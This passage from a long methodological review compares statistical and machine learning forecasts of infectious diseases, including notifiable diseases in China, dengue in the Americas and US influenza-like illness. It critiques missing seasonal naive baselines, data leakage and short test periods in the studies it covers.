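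The θ term affects only the first month of a forecast. If Zhang and colleagues forecast all of 2012 from the end of 2011, as their description suggests, each schistosomiasis forecast from February to December was the rate for the same month in 2011. All nine chosen models include a seasonal difference, so each starts from the previous year's value.

| Disease | Straight line | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | SVM | Best method, according to the study |
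|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brucellosis | 19.7% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 16.7% | ARIMA |
| Gonorrhea | 15.1% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.4% | SVM |
| Hemorrhagic fever | 55.3% | 18.2% | 12.5% | 17.6% | ARIMA |
| Hepatitis A | 9.0% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 8.9% | SVM |
| Hepatitis B | 9.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 9.4% | SVM |
| Scarlet fever | 18.3% | 59.1% | 175.6% | 32.8% | Straight line |
| Schistosomiasis | 30.0% | 28.8% | 27.1% | 24.9% | SVM |
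| Syphilis | 13.6% | 7.4% | 10.9% | 8.3% | SVM |
| Typhoid fever | 50.7% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 14.4% | Exponential smoothing |

The percentages are each method's MAPE in 2012. Zhang and colleagues judged the methods by MAPE for rare diseases, mean absolute error for moderately common ones and root mean square error for common ones. By these criteria, the SVM was best for five diseases and ARIMA for two. By MAPE alone, each was best for three.

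A closer fit to past data did not reliably mean more accurate forecasts. Exponential smoothing fitted the 2005–2011 data more closely than ARIMA for all nine diseases, but ARIMA had the lower MAPE in 2012 for six of them. For brucellosis, the SVM's error rose from 4% on the training years to 17% on the test year, while ARIMA's stayed at about 15%.

### What a single test year can show

ARIMA forecast scarlet fever very poorly, with a MAPE of 176%, which is possible only if forecasts were far too high. The mean absolute error (0.389 per 100,000 people) and root mean square error (0.393) were nearly equal, which happens only when every month's miss is about the same size. The model therefore seems to have overshot by roughly 0.39 per 100,000 in almost every month, for a disease with an average rate of 0.21.

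Zhang and colleagues blame a level shift, since scarlet fever was more common in 2011 and 2012 than in the six years before. Their model had an autoregressive term on the year-on-year change, so it probably added the 2011 jump a second time. The straight line hardly reacted to the jump and was more accurate, although it had explained only 13% of the variation in the seasonally adjusted training data. The twelve monthly errors reflect the same mistake about the level, so a different test year could have reversed the ranking.

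The low MAPEs for hepatitis B reveal little about the methods because the series was so stable. The rate had almost no trend and a mild seasonal pattern, and all four methods had MAPEs of 8% to 10%. The straight line's slope was indistinguishable from zero, so its forecast was practically the average for each month, and ARIMA improved on it by only 1.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' standard errors also suggest caution. For brucellosis, the standard error of ARIMA's MAPE was 24 percentage points, and the four methods were within about 5 points of each other.

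Yearly data leave even fewer points for testing forecasts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spatio-temporal evolution and trend prediction*, fitted an ARIMA(1,1,1) to 13 yearly rates for China's Class B diseases combined, a group that includes tuberculosis, viral hepatitis and syphilis. They tested it only on the 2020 rate. The model forecast 207.67 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 190.35, an error of 9.1% by the formula in their methods section, though they report 8.34%. Repeating the 2019 rate would have given an error of 15.6%, so ARIMA beat this persistence baseline. But the rate fell more in 2020 than in any earlier year of the series, and any model that forecast a decline would also have beaten the baseline.

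Wang and colleagues considered a model reliable if its error was below 10%. Their provincial models met that standard everywhere except Hubei, where the COVID-19 epidemic began, and they left Hubei out of their forecasts for 2021 to 2024.

### The same month last year

The natural benchmark for a seasonal model is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month of the previous year. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included this forecast, although for yearly totals it would be the same as persistence.

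In *Application and comparison of ARIMA, LSTM, and ARIMA-LSTM models*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) fitted models to monthly cases of foodborne disease in Liaoning Province from 2015 to 2023 and forecast cases for 2024. The alternatives to ARIMA included a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences.

| Forecast for 2024 | Root mean square error (cases) | Mean absolute error (cases) | MAPE |
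|---|---|---|---|
| Same month in 2023 | 204 | 147 | 15.6% |
| SARIMA(2,0,0)(0,1,1)₁₂ | 300 | 187 | 16.4% |
| LSTM | 409 | 226 | 17.2% |

Forecasts that repeated the previous year's counts were more accurate than both models on every measure. ARIMA's largest miss was in August, when it forecast 2,651 cases and 3,484 occurred. Its 95% interval for January ran from −1,217 to 1,681 cases, which is useless for planning. ARIMA's MAPE of 16.4% is good by the rule of thumb that Du and colleagues quote, which sets the range at 10% to 20%, even though repeating the previous year's counts gave a smaller error.

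They recommend a different model, a hybrid in which an LSTM forecasts ARIMA's errors, with a reported MAPE of 0.08%. That figure almost certainly results from leakage. The hybrid's forecast was about 0.44 below the true count in eleven of the twelve months (276.56 for 277 cases, 181.56 for 182 and 420.56 for 421, for example), which could hardly happen unless the true counts had entered the calculation. Its forecasts for 2025, when the outcomes were still unknown, are nearly identical to the plain ARIMA forecasts for 2024, and for August both are 2,651.36.

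Seasonal terms do not always improve forecasts. *Impact of policy shifts and festival holidays on tuberculosis surveillance* (2026) compared models of monthly tuberculosis cases in Southwest China on data from 2024. A plain ARIMA(1,1,1) had a MAPE of 24.5%, against 29.5% for a seasonal ARIMA, 31.9% for exponential smoothing and 33.6% for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers preferred the seasonal ARIMA because the plain model can't represent a yearly cycle. The difference between the two was less than half a case a month, so the test gives little reason to choose either.

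### Comparisons across more diseases and methods

Li, Rui and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal shifts in 24 notifiable infectious diseases in China*, trained six kinds of model on monthly data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them on 2018 and 2019. Seasonal ARIMA was the most accurate for eight diseases, and a hybrid that averages ARIMA with three other methods was the most accurate for another eight. Exponential smoothing was best for three, a Bayesian structural model for three, a neural network for two, and Prophet for none. This is good evidence that ARIMA is competitive on ordinary notification data. However, the comparison did not include a seasonal naive forecast. The researchers also left 2019 out of the rubella test because an outbreak that year had a large effect on the models, although a health department would have had to forecast during that outbreak.

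In *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time*, Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues (2022) forecast monthly cases of campylobacteriosis (a bacterial gut infection), typhoid and Q fever (an infection caught mainly from livestock) by region in Australia, Israel and the United States. They rejected ARIMA and ARIMAX before testing because the counts were not normally distributed and the models had difficulty converging with 46 explanatory variables, which included weather, population density and sanitation. Instead, they used GLARMA, an autoregressive model for counts. They trained the machine learning models on data from up to seven countries through 2017 and tested all the remaining models on data from January to August 2018.

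XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last, had the lowest overall error for all three diseases. The version without region names did best. GLARMA performed about as well as one of the two neural networks, and the other was the worst of all. The ranking is less clear in the details:

- **Rare diseases.** US regions averaged 0.06 cases of Q fever a month, and all the models did about equally well there. GLARMA was the best model for typhoid in the regions with the most cases.
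- **Horizon.** Every forecast started from the end of 2017, so the one-month forecasts are all for January and the longest are all for June to August. The test can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of season.
- **Inputs.** The tree models learned from several countries and dozens of variables, so their advantage may come from the extra data as much as from the method. Past case counts were still among the most important inputs.

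Dixon and colleagues did not report a seasonal naive or persistence forecast either, so their results show which model was better but not whether any of them was more accurate than these simple methods.

Kane, Price and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of ARIMA and Random Forest time series models*, ran a stricter test, although on weekly outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in Egyptian poultry. Their rolling-origin test covered about 300 weeks, from January 2007 to October 2012. Each week they refitted both models and forecast the next week's number of outbreaks.

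| Mean square error | ARIMA | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole series | 27.0 | 6.3 |
| Forecasting one week ahead | 28.7 | 24.8 |

The random forest's error was less than a quarter of ARIMA's on the fitted data, but 14% lower in the forecasts, where the random forest typically missed by about 5.0 outbreaks and ARIMA by about 5.4. Both models failed to predict the sharp winter increases.

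Kane and colleagues suggest that ARIMA was less accurate than the random forest because the number of outbreaks may depend nonlinearly on the numbers in earlier weeks. The count from three weeks earlier was among the forest's most useful inputs, and their fitted ARIMA model had no term for it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because moving-average terms carry the influence of older weeks indirectly. They also point out that sudden increases skewed the errors, which ARIMA assumes are normally distributed. This explanation is more convincing, particularly because ARIMA sometimes forecast negative numbers of outbreaks. Taking logarithms of the counts might have reduced both problems, but they do not describe trying it. They also did not test a forecast based on the same week of the previous year, an obvious comparison for a disease that surges every winter.

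Newer comparisons tend to favor models trained in advance on large collections of time series. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), such models generally had the lowest errors, with exceptions such as chickenpox. Its results by country cover fifteen methods but not ARIMA, so they don't show how far behind ARIMA would be.

### Hand, foot and mouth disease after 2020

Hand, foot and mouth disease is a viral infection of young children with a strong seasonal pattern. In *Analysis and forecast of hand, foot, and mouth disease epidemic trends*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted 694,145 cases in Guangzhou, in southern China, from 2013 to 2023. Cases peaked twice in most years and were higher every other year. In 2020, while masks, distancing and school closures were in place, cases collapsed and the usual double peak disappeared. Cases then climbed back to a marked high in 2023. The timing also shifted,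 from weeks 22–43 in 2022 to weeks 18–32 in 2023.

A break like the one in 2020 distorts a seasonal model's forecasts for two years. Forecasts for 2020 that relied on 2019 were far too high. For 2021, a model with a seasonal difference would have used the abnormally low counts of 2020 as its baseline and forecast another quiet year. The two-year cycle adds to the problem, because one skipped epidemic can shift which years have high counts.

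Luo and colleagues fitted a SARIMA(2,0,2)(0,0,1) to the series, with no differencing. Its only seasonal term uses the forecast error from one year earlier, so the model does not represent the two-year cycle. It forecast a decline in 2024, followed by a stable period with small fluctuations. Luo and colleagues note that a decline fits the historical pattern, but forecasts from a model of this kind return toward its average after any peak. The second year is flat because the seasonal term drops out of forecasts more than a year past the last observation. They set aside the data from week 27 of 2023 as a test, but report neither the error for those weeks nor a comparison with a seasonal naive forecast. The article appeared in September 2025, after the 2024 season had ended, but does not compare the forecast with that season's data.

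Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China*, trained seasonal ARIMA models for Ziyang County on data up to 2021 and forecast all of 2022 and 2023.

| Disease | Average miss (cases a month) | MAPE | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Average width of the interval (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 10.7 | 34% | 100% | 69 |
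| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 22.6 | 321% | 100% | 515 |
| Influenza, trained from 2013 | 129.8 | 553% | 63% | 196 |
| Influenza, trained from 2018 | 127.2 | 451% | 92% | 882 |

Months with few cases inflate the percentage errors for hand, foot and mouth disease, and some of its forecasts were negative. Its intervals contained every outcome only because they were so wide. The tuberculosis forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast equal to the average of the two test years. With the longer training period, updating the influenza forecast every month increased the average miss from 130 cases to 156. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the end of COVID-19 restrictions, changes in testing and reporting, and sparse data. They did not compare the models with a seasonal naive forecast.

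Some researchers instead use the break to estimate what the restrictions achieved. Li and colleagues retrained their best model for each disease on data up to 2019 and treated its forecasts as the number of cases to expect without the pandemic. Reported cases of hand, foot and mouth disease were 70% below the forecast in the first three months of 2020 and 49% below it over the whole period of restrictions. These gaps combine the effect of the restrictions with reduced reporting and the model's own error, and no later data can show what would have happened without the restrictions. *Temporal trends in reported vector-borne diseases in China*, a 2026 study, used the same approach with only five years of training data. It found dengue and malaria mostly below the forecasts, but leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies, persistently above them. The restrictions are unlikely to have caused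 that increase, so the forecast may have been too low.

Forecasters can also replace data from the pandemic with estimates of what would have happened without COVID-19. *Exploring different modelling approaches to forecast the community acute respiratory infections burden* did this for monthly rates of respiratory illness in Italian children from March 2020 to February 2022, then used the simulated values in forecasting the 2023/24 season. The MAPE was 7.5% for exponential smoothing, 6.8% for TBATS (a more flexible relative), and 29.9% for seasonal ARIMA. The simulated values gave the first two models a usable seasonal pattern, but seasonal ARIMA remained inaccurate.

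## Dengue in Mexico, Puerto Rico, Peru and Brazil

Dengue is seasonal, but last year's count predicts this year's much less well than it does for most of the diseases in the Chinese studies. Mexico reported more than 50,000 cases in 1997, fewer than 2,000 in 2000 and over 100,000 in 2009. The size of an epidemic depends partly on which types of the virus are circulating and how many people are immune to them, and monthly case counts show neither directly. Temperature, humidity and rain affect how mosquitoes breed, how long they live and how well they transmit the virus. Many researchers have therefore added weather variables to seasonal ARIMA models to try to predict the years with large epidemics.

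### Thirty-nine models for Mexico

Johansson and colleagues tested this on monthly cases from 1985 to 2012, for the whole country and for the 17 states that had reported cases in at least half of the months up to 2007. They fitted their models to data from 1985–1989, then moved through 1990–2007 one month at a time, refitting each model and forecasting the next one to six months. This gave 216 forecasts per model at each horizon. They kept 2008–2012 for a final test of the selected models.

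Two of the 39 models were plain averages, one of all past months and one of the same calendar month in past years. Twelve used only weather, sixteen used only past cases, and nine used both. In the national data, the calendar-month average had an R² of about 0.24, and none of the weather-only models beat it. A model with a single monthly autoregressive term was much more accurate than the calendar-month average one month ahead but less accurate two months ahead. Adding a yearly term produced a model that beat all of these at every horizon.

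The best national model overall was a SARIMA(1,0,0)(3,1,0)₁₂, and the best across the states was a SARIMA(1,0,0)(2,1,0)₁₂. If D(t) is the change in the logged count from the same month a year earlier, the state model is

D(t) = G(t) + φ·[D(t−1) − G(t−1)] + e(t), with G(t) = Φ₁·D(t−12) + Φ₂·D(t−24)

G(t) is the year-on-year change that the previous two years suggest. The φ term adds part of last month's departure from that pattern, so if cases were above it in June, the forecast for July is higher too. In every state φ was positive and both yearly coefficients were negative, with the second smaller in size. A steep rise last year therefore lowers this year's forecast relative to last year's count.

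Johansson and colleagues relate the shrinking negative coefficients to immunity, which can limit transmission for a while after a large outbreak. That makes biological sense, but the coefficients alone aren't enough to confirm it. If Φ₁ were −2/3 and Φ₂ were −1/3, the yearly part of the model would average the last three years' logged counts for that month. A model that smooths out unusual years would show the same pattern whether or not immunity caused the dips in cases.

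Adding a non-seasonal difference, as in the Guadeloupe model, made the Mexican forecasts worse. This differencing carries the latest level of cases forward, but dengue case counts soon move away from that level.

Adding weather data barely improved the forecasts. For the national data, including the temperature four months earlier slightly improved forecasts three months ahead, but the models without weather were best at all other horizons. For the states, adding weather to the two leading SARIMA models generally increased the error.

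Johansson and colleagues also chose a "local" model for each state, the one with the lowest relative MAE one to three months ahead in 1990–2007. Nine of the 17 local models included a weather variable. In the final test, the local models were more accurate in most states at one and two months, but by so little that the "common" SARIMA(1,0,0)(2,1,0)₁₂ was still 0.1% more accurate on average. At three to six months, the common model was more than 4% more accurate. Jalisco was the only state where weather clearly helped in both periods, and the temperature model chosen for Michoacán forecast poorly in the final test. With three weather variables, several lags and 17 states to choose from, some combinations will look useful by chance.

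Neither kind of model predicted the largest outbreaks well. Both underestimated the 2010 epidemic, especially in Jalisco and Nayarit, and often missed major epidemics three months ahead. The prediction intervals reflected this uncertainty but were too wide to be useful. The national model could sometimes distinguish a low season from a high one a month ahead, but was less able to do so two months ahead. At three months or more, the 95% interval for the peak generally ran from close to zero to more cases than Mexico had ever reported. Johansson and colleagues concluded that these models alone would be of little use to health departments more than a month ahead.

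Forecasting in real time would have been even harder, because the test used final counts. A forecaster would have had only an incomplete count for the latest month, which the φ term depends on. The models also needed about 12 years of data before their accuracy stabilized.

### An open challenge in Iquitos and San Juan

Health departments also want to know early in a dengue season how bad it will be. In 2015, several US government agencies invited researchers to forecast this for Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) reported the results for 16 teams.

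Each team forecast the week in which cases would peak, the number of cases in that week, and the season's total. Teams made these forecasts at the start of each season and every four weeks after that, 13 times per season. Each forecast spread probability over fixed ranges, 52 for the peak week and 11 for each of the other two targets. The log score was the logarithm of the probability a team had given to the range that came true. A "null" forecast, used as a reference, gave every range the same probability and would score −3.95 for the peak week and −2.40 for each of the others.

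The teams first submitted forecasts for four seasons in the training data, 2005/2006 to 2008/2009. They then received the data for 2009/2010 to 2012/2013 and had two weeks to forecast those four seasons with the same model. This made it hard to tune a model to the test seasons, but not impossible, because the teams already had the data from after each forecast date and had only promised not to use it.

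The baseline was a SARIMA model for each city, (1,0,0)(3,1,0)₁₂ for Iquitos and (1,0,0)(4,1,0)₁₂ for San Juan, with four and five coefficients. Both resemble the best models for Mexico. These were the top teams over the first 24 weeks of the test seasons:

| Target | Iquitos | San Juan | Did teams beat the SARIMA baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak week | University of California, San Francisco | VectorBiTE | No, the baseline was the most skillful |
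| Cases in the peak week | Breaking Bad Bone Fever | Areté | Yes, many did |
| Season total | Breaking Bad Bone Fever | Delphi | Yes, many did |

The SARIMA baseline had an advantage in predicting the peak week because dengue seasons mostly follow their usual timing, which the model's yearly terms capture. It was also the best calibrated of all the models, meaning that events it gave a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. It was less good at predicting the season's size. Early in the season, many of the teams' forecasts were worse than the null forecast. At both 12 and 24 weeks into the 2012/2013 season, the forecasts ranged from one of the lowest peaks on record to one of the highest.

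Johansson and colleagues then used a regression to compare types of model, adjusting for the week of the forecast, the city, the number of ranges and the size and timing of the season.

| Type of model | Difference in log score | 95% interval | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, against a single model | +1.02 | 0.91 to 1.13 | about 2.8 times as much |
| With mechanistic parts, against purely statistical | −0.65 | −0.80 to −0.49 | about half as much |
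| With climate data, against without | −0.14 | −0.19 to −0.09 | about 13% less |

The last column gives the differences as ratios. Scores rose by 0.043 with each week of the season, so using an ensemble raised scores about as much as another 24 weeks of data. Mechanistic models, which represent how the infection spreads, may have scored lower partly because their uncertainty is harder to estimate.

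Much of the ensembles' advantage probably came from avoiding extreme confidence. Numerous teams gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred, which would have scored minus infinity. For the overall comparison, the researchers replaced those zeros with 0.001, which still scores −6.9. An average of several models rarely gives any outcome zero probability. A simple average of the 16 teams and the SARIMA baseline beat most individual models. It was also the only forecast to beat the null forecast, which gives all outcomes equal probability, on every target, so the baseline alone failed to do so on at least one.

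The regression's intervals are narrower than the evidence warrants. The study covered eight seasons in two cities, and the teams chose their own methods, so differences between methods may partly reflect differences in the teams' skill. Ten of the 16 teams used the climate data supplied for the challenge. Their models scored lower, so they gained nothing overall from the data, but climate may still matter for dengue. Scores were also lower in seasons with high peaks, which health departments most need to foresee.

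### Brazil's forecasting challenges

Brazil has since run the largest tests of dengue forecasts. Infodengue, an early-warning system led by the research institute Fiocruz and the Getulio Vargas Foundation, launched the first in June 2024. According to Fiocruz, six teams produced forecasts for two test years in each of five states. The organizers then combined the models into an ensemble forecast for 2025.

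One of the test years was 2024, when Brazil had a record epidemic and dengue spread to the south of the country and to higher altitudes that had no earlier outbreaks on record. A model that relies on the history of each place has little useful data in such a year. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, the organizers' account, found that no model was consistently the best across years and states, especially in 2024. The Brazilian health authorities adopted the ensemble for planning.

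The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) took part with a Bayesian regression model that uses temperature, rainfall and drought. BSC's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the model was among the best in the 2024 epidemic, particularly at capturing the outbreak's unusual course, though this is BSC's account of its own result. The test also began in June 2024, after the usual peak of the dengue season, so the teams already knew that the year had been exceptional.

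The second challenge, in 2025, covered every Brazilian state and drew 15 teams with 19 models. Teams could use data up to week 25 of a year, in late June, and had to forecast every week from week 41, in October, to week 40 of the following year (Coelho 2025, *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025*). The forecasts therefore ranged from 16 to about 67 weeks ahead. Teams forecast the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25 and then 2025–26, which had not yet begun.

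At that distance, the ordinary autoregressive term of a SARIMA model is nearly useless. Even if φ were 0.9 a week, only 18% of a departure from the usual pattern would remain after 16 weeks, and about 1% after 40, when the season is near its peak. The forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the yearly terms. This is a particular problem for 2024–25, because a seasonal difference starts from the previous year's counts, which included the record epidemic.

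Four of the 19 models dropped out, three because of problems with their methods and one because it submitted no forecast. The other 15 were five machine learning models, four Bayesian models, three mechanistic models and three autoregressive models, one of them a SARIMAX from the State University of Rio de Janeiro. One machine learning entry used Chronos, a neural network pretrained on a large collection of time series from many fields. According to the teams' presentations (Mosqlimate, the challenge's co-organizer, 2025), the team trained it further on weekly dengue cases from Brazilian municipalities and gave it an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The team had to set negative forecasts to zero, and ARIMA models of raw counts can also produce negative forecasts.

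To compare large and small states, the organizers divided each model's total WIS by the number of cases in the season. They ranked the models on the first two test seasons and combined the best five by taking the median of their forecasts at each probability level. In an earlier presentation of the results, Coelho reported that this ensemble was 12% more accurate on average than the best model, and more consistent from state to state. The 12% figure doesn't show how the SARIMAX or Chronos models did on their own. BSC says the updated version of its climate model was again among the top performers.

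The first two test seasons were over before the 2025 challenge began, and the third was in its last weeks by late September, when at least one team had its model ready. Only the 2025–26 forecast was therefore a prospective test, and it seems to have been far too high. Coelho presented a forecast of 1.8 million probable cases in Brazil, 65% to 70% of them in the southeast. The Pan American Health Organization's *Report on the epidemiological situation of dengue in endemic countries* (2026) counted 1.57 million suspected cases in the whole of the Americas in the first 32 weeks of 2026, 58% fewer than in the same weeks of 2025. The Correio do Povo article *Aedes aegypti* reported a 70% fall in Brazil in a year.

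Brazil recorded about 1.66 million probable cases in 2025, so a 70% fall would leave about half a million. The forecast season starts in October and the official totals follow the calendar year, but that difference could not explain a gap of more than a million cases. Repeating the 2025 total would have been only slightly closer than the ensemble's forecast.

Forecasts for the previous season had been much better. *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* gave a 50% chance that Brazil would have fewer than 1.53 million cases in 2024–25, a 75% chance of fewer than 2.21 million and a 90% chance of fewer than 3.80 million. The 1.66 million cases of 2025 fall between the first two limits. The limits were higher than for the two seasons before, mainly because the model's data now included the record epidemic. Higher limits were reasonable for 2025, when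 cases were still high, but a model newly fitted to data from a record year can easily forecast too many cases once the epidemic is over.

### Why studies disagree about climate

Several smaller studies found climate variables more useful than the Mexican study or the 2015 challenge did. In Guadeloupe, temperature reduced the error of a SARIMA model. In recent comparisons for Rio de Janeiro, SARIMAX did better than plain ARIMA, and a neural network with climate data did better still. Neural networks that include climate and cases in neighboring states have also done well for Brazilian states. Other studies find less reason to replace SARIMA. *Predictive Modeling of Dengue Outbreaks* compared it with three machine learning methods on 2012 to 2022 data from the Brazilian city of São Carlos. SARIMA best captured the seasonal pattern, while XGBoost was the strongest machine learning method and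 identified general patterns, including the epidemic peaks.

The studies disagree partly because of the length of their tests. The Guadeloupe result depends on a single year. In Mexico, weather data appeared to improve forecasts for nine of 17 states over 18 years, but most of that advantage disappeared in the next five. A study of one city with one or two test years can't detect such a change, or show whether a model that did well in an epidemic year would do well in a quiet one.

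Whether weather data improve a forecast also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Favorable weather raises the number of mosquitoes first and the number of cases some weeks later, so for a one-month forecast the latest counts already contain much of its effect. A SARIMA model also includes the average effect of the seasons through its yearly terms. Weather data can therefore help only when the weather differs from a normal year and its effect has not yet appeared in the counts. In the Mexican data, a temperature reading might help only with forecasts roughly three or four months ahead.

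Measured weather can support forecasts only a limited time ahead, five weeks in the case of the Guadeloupe model. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* describes an earlier Brazilian model that used temperature and rainfall from the three months before the month being forecast, so it could not have forecast a whole season from measured weather. BSC's model for 2025 used temperature averaged over six months and lagged by one month, and an El Niño index lagged by seven months. With data ending in June, even the El Niño readings would cover forecasts only up to about January, before dengue usually peaks.

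A retrospective test can hide this problem. If a researcher uses a SARIMAX model to forecast a full held-out year from a single date, and supplies the temperatures measured during that year, the test shows how accurate the model would be with a perfect weather forecast, which no health department has. Teams in the Brazilian challenge could not do this for 2025–26. The group from Imperial College London trained a separate set of random forests to forecast the weather and fed the results into its dengue model, so any error in the weather forecast carries over into the dengue forecast.

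Climate data should help most in unusual years, when temperature and rainfall depart from the pattern that the yearly terms already contain. BSC's 2024 results fit this explanation. Its model was also trained on data from many places, which include more varied weather than the single city's history used to fit a SARIMA model. But 2024 was one epidemic, and a model that is better in one extreme year may not be better on average.

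The 2026–27 season will be another test, with forecasters expecting a very strong El Niño. The third Brazilian challenge attracted 27 teams, and its ensemble combines 22 models. Jornal de Uberaba's *País pode chegar a 860 mil casos prováveis de dengue em 2027* (2026) reports a forecast of about 860,000 cases, with an 80% interval from 560,000 to 1.6 million and a peak in April 2027. Three of the models use climate variables, and their estimates differ on the size and location of El Niño's effect in Brazil. The forecasters therefore advise the health ministry to treat El Niño as a reason for contingency plans and closer monitoring with short-term models, but not to base its numbers on it.

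## Visits for influenza-like illness in the United States

Most influenza forecasts in the United States cover only the next four weeks, far less than Brazil's dengue forecasts. Recent figures are still informative over that period, so autoregressive models should be at their most accurate. Forecasters have weekly data going back to 1997, and since 2013 they have been able to compare methods on the same targets in FluSight, a yearly challenge run by CDC.

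### The target and its revisions

The series comes from ILINet, a network of clinics and doctors' offices. Each week, providers tell CDC how many patients they saw and how many of them had an influenza-like illness, which means a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. According to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, about 2,200 providers reported in a typical week in 2018. CDC calculates the percentage of all visits that were for influenza-like illness, weighting each state by its population. Patients do not need a positive influenza test to be counted, so other viruses that cause the same symptoms also raise the percentage.

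Each reporting week ends on Saturday, and CDC publishes its figure the following Friday, then revises it as late reports arrive. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, found that CDC eventually changed about 10% of first figures by more than half a percentage point. In Region 9, which includes California and Arizona, it changed over half of them by that much, compared with less than 1% in Region 5, around the Great Lakes. Revisions can also change the recorded start of a season. In early 2016, the data for Region 2, which includes New York and New Jersey, put the start in the second week of the year. A revision in March moved it back to late December, and another in May moved it forward to the fourth week of the year.

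When a team submits its forecast, the newest figure is about two weeks old. A one-week-ahead forecast therefore estimates a week that has already ended, a two-week-ahead forecast covers the current week, and a four-week-ahead forecast extends only about two weeks into the future.

### How FluSight worked

A CDC speaker recalled in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* that, in the early 2010s, researchers often published influenza forecasts months or years after the season, using different targets and accuracy measures. Starting with the 2013–14 season, CDC asked teams to submit forecasts every week during the season, for the whole country and ten regions. The targets were the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness in each of the next four weeks, the week the season would start, the week it would peak and the height of the peak.

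The score was a lenient version of the log score, based on the total probability that a forecast gave to values within half a percentage point of the outcome. For an outcome of 3.0%, it counted everything from 2.5% to 3.5%. Researchers usually average the logarithms and convert the result back into a probability, called the forecast skill. A skill of 0.5 means that the forecasts typically put half their probability within that range of the outcome.

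The 2015–16 challenge drew 14 models from 11 teams. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) reports that skill was highest for short-term forecasts and the height of the peak, and generally low for the start of the season and the timing of the peak.

### Three autoregressive methods on five seasons

Kandula and Shaman tested three methods available in free software: an automatically chosen ARIMA model, an ARIMA model of seasonally adjusted data, and an autoregressive neural network. They refitted each method every week of the 2012/13 to 2016/17 seasons, for the country and the ten regions, using the figures CDC had published by then.

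The three methods also used a nowcast, an estimate of the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness in the week after CDC's latest figure. It came from a random forest trained on the frequency of flu-related Google searches. The methods treated the nowcast as one more observation and forecast the following three weeks from it. Because the nowcast served as the one-week-ahead forecast for all three, the comparison between them covers only two to four weeks ahead, with 4,983 forecasts from each method.

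| Weeks ahead | ARIMA | ARIMA, seasonally adjusted | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 32.3% | 26.9% |

The table shows the average error of the central forecast as a percentage of the actual value. If 4% of visits were for influenza-like illness, a typical four-week ARIMA forecast would be off by about 1.2 percentage points. The neural network was slightly more accurate than ARIMA at every horizon, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its forecast intervals were probably too narrow at times, since artificially widening them improved its scores.

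Accuracy differed more between regions than between methods, and the two measures of accuracy ranked the regions differently. ARIMA's average error was 18% in Region 6 (Texas and its neighbors) and 39% in Region 10 (the Pacific Northwest and Alaska), yet its skill was about 0.30 in Region 6 and 0.52 in Region 10. The half-point window explains much of this. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance System* puts the 2020–21 threshold between background illness and flu season at 3.9% of visits in Region 6 and 1.6% in Region 10, so half a point is a much larger relative error in Region 10. Kandula and Shaman suggest scaling the window to the size of the outcome.

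Kandula and Shaman then compared their three methods with 21 established models, some from their own university, over the same five seasons. All three had higher average skill than any of the 21. Their advantage came from the shorter horizons, and the best established models were ahead at four weeks. Without the nowcast, overall skill fell by 14%, and ARIMA ranked 10th, the seasonally adjusted version 11th and the neural network 12th. At least six of the models ranked above them used nowcasts, so much of the original lead came from the search data.

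In the 2016/17 season, the three methods outscored all 29 entries in that year's FluSight challenge, even without the nowcast. The seasonally adjusted ARIMA model had the highest skill (0.468), followed by ordinary ARIMA (0.458) and the neural network (0.419), the reverse of their order over the five seasons.

Kandula and Shaman made all of these forecasts after the seasons had ended, whereas the 29 teams had to forecast the season as it unfolded. The results are good evidence that simple autoregression can compete with specialized flu models, but weaker evidence that it would have won.

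### Twenty-two models on seven seasons

Reich and colleagues compared 22 models from five institutions over the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons. These forecasts were also largely retrospective, because the teams began working together only in 2017. The teams agreed to fit their models only to earlier data and, where an archive existed, to use the figures available at the time of each forecast.

The baseline was a historical average, which forecasts the same seasonal pattern every year regardless of current conditions. At one week ahead, 15 of the 22 models beat it in at least six of the seven seasons, but only seven models did at four weeks. A persistence baseline would have been a harder test at one week, but neither this study nor Kandula and Shaman's includes one.

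The comparison included two seasonal ARIMA models that used only CDC's data. The one with a seasonal difference ranked 6th overall and the one without ranked 10th, a similar position to Kandula and Shaman's methods without the nowcast. The top model was an ensemble. The regional results suggest what held SARIMA back:

| Skill, one to four weeks ahead | Historical average | SARIMA with a seasonal difference | Best compartmental model |
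|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Region 5 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Region 9 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

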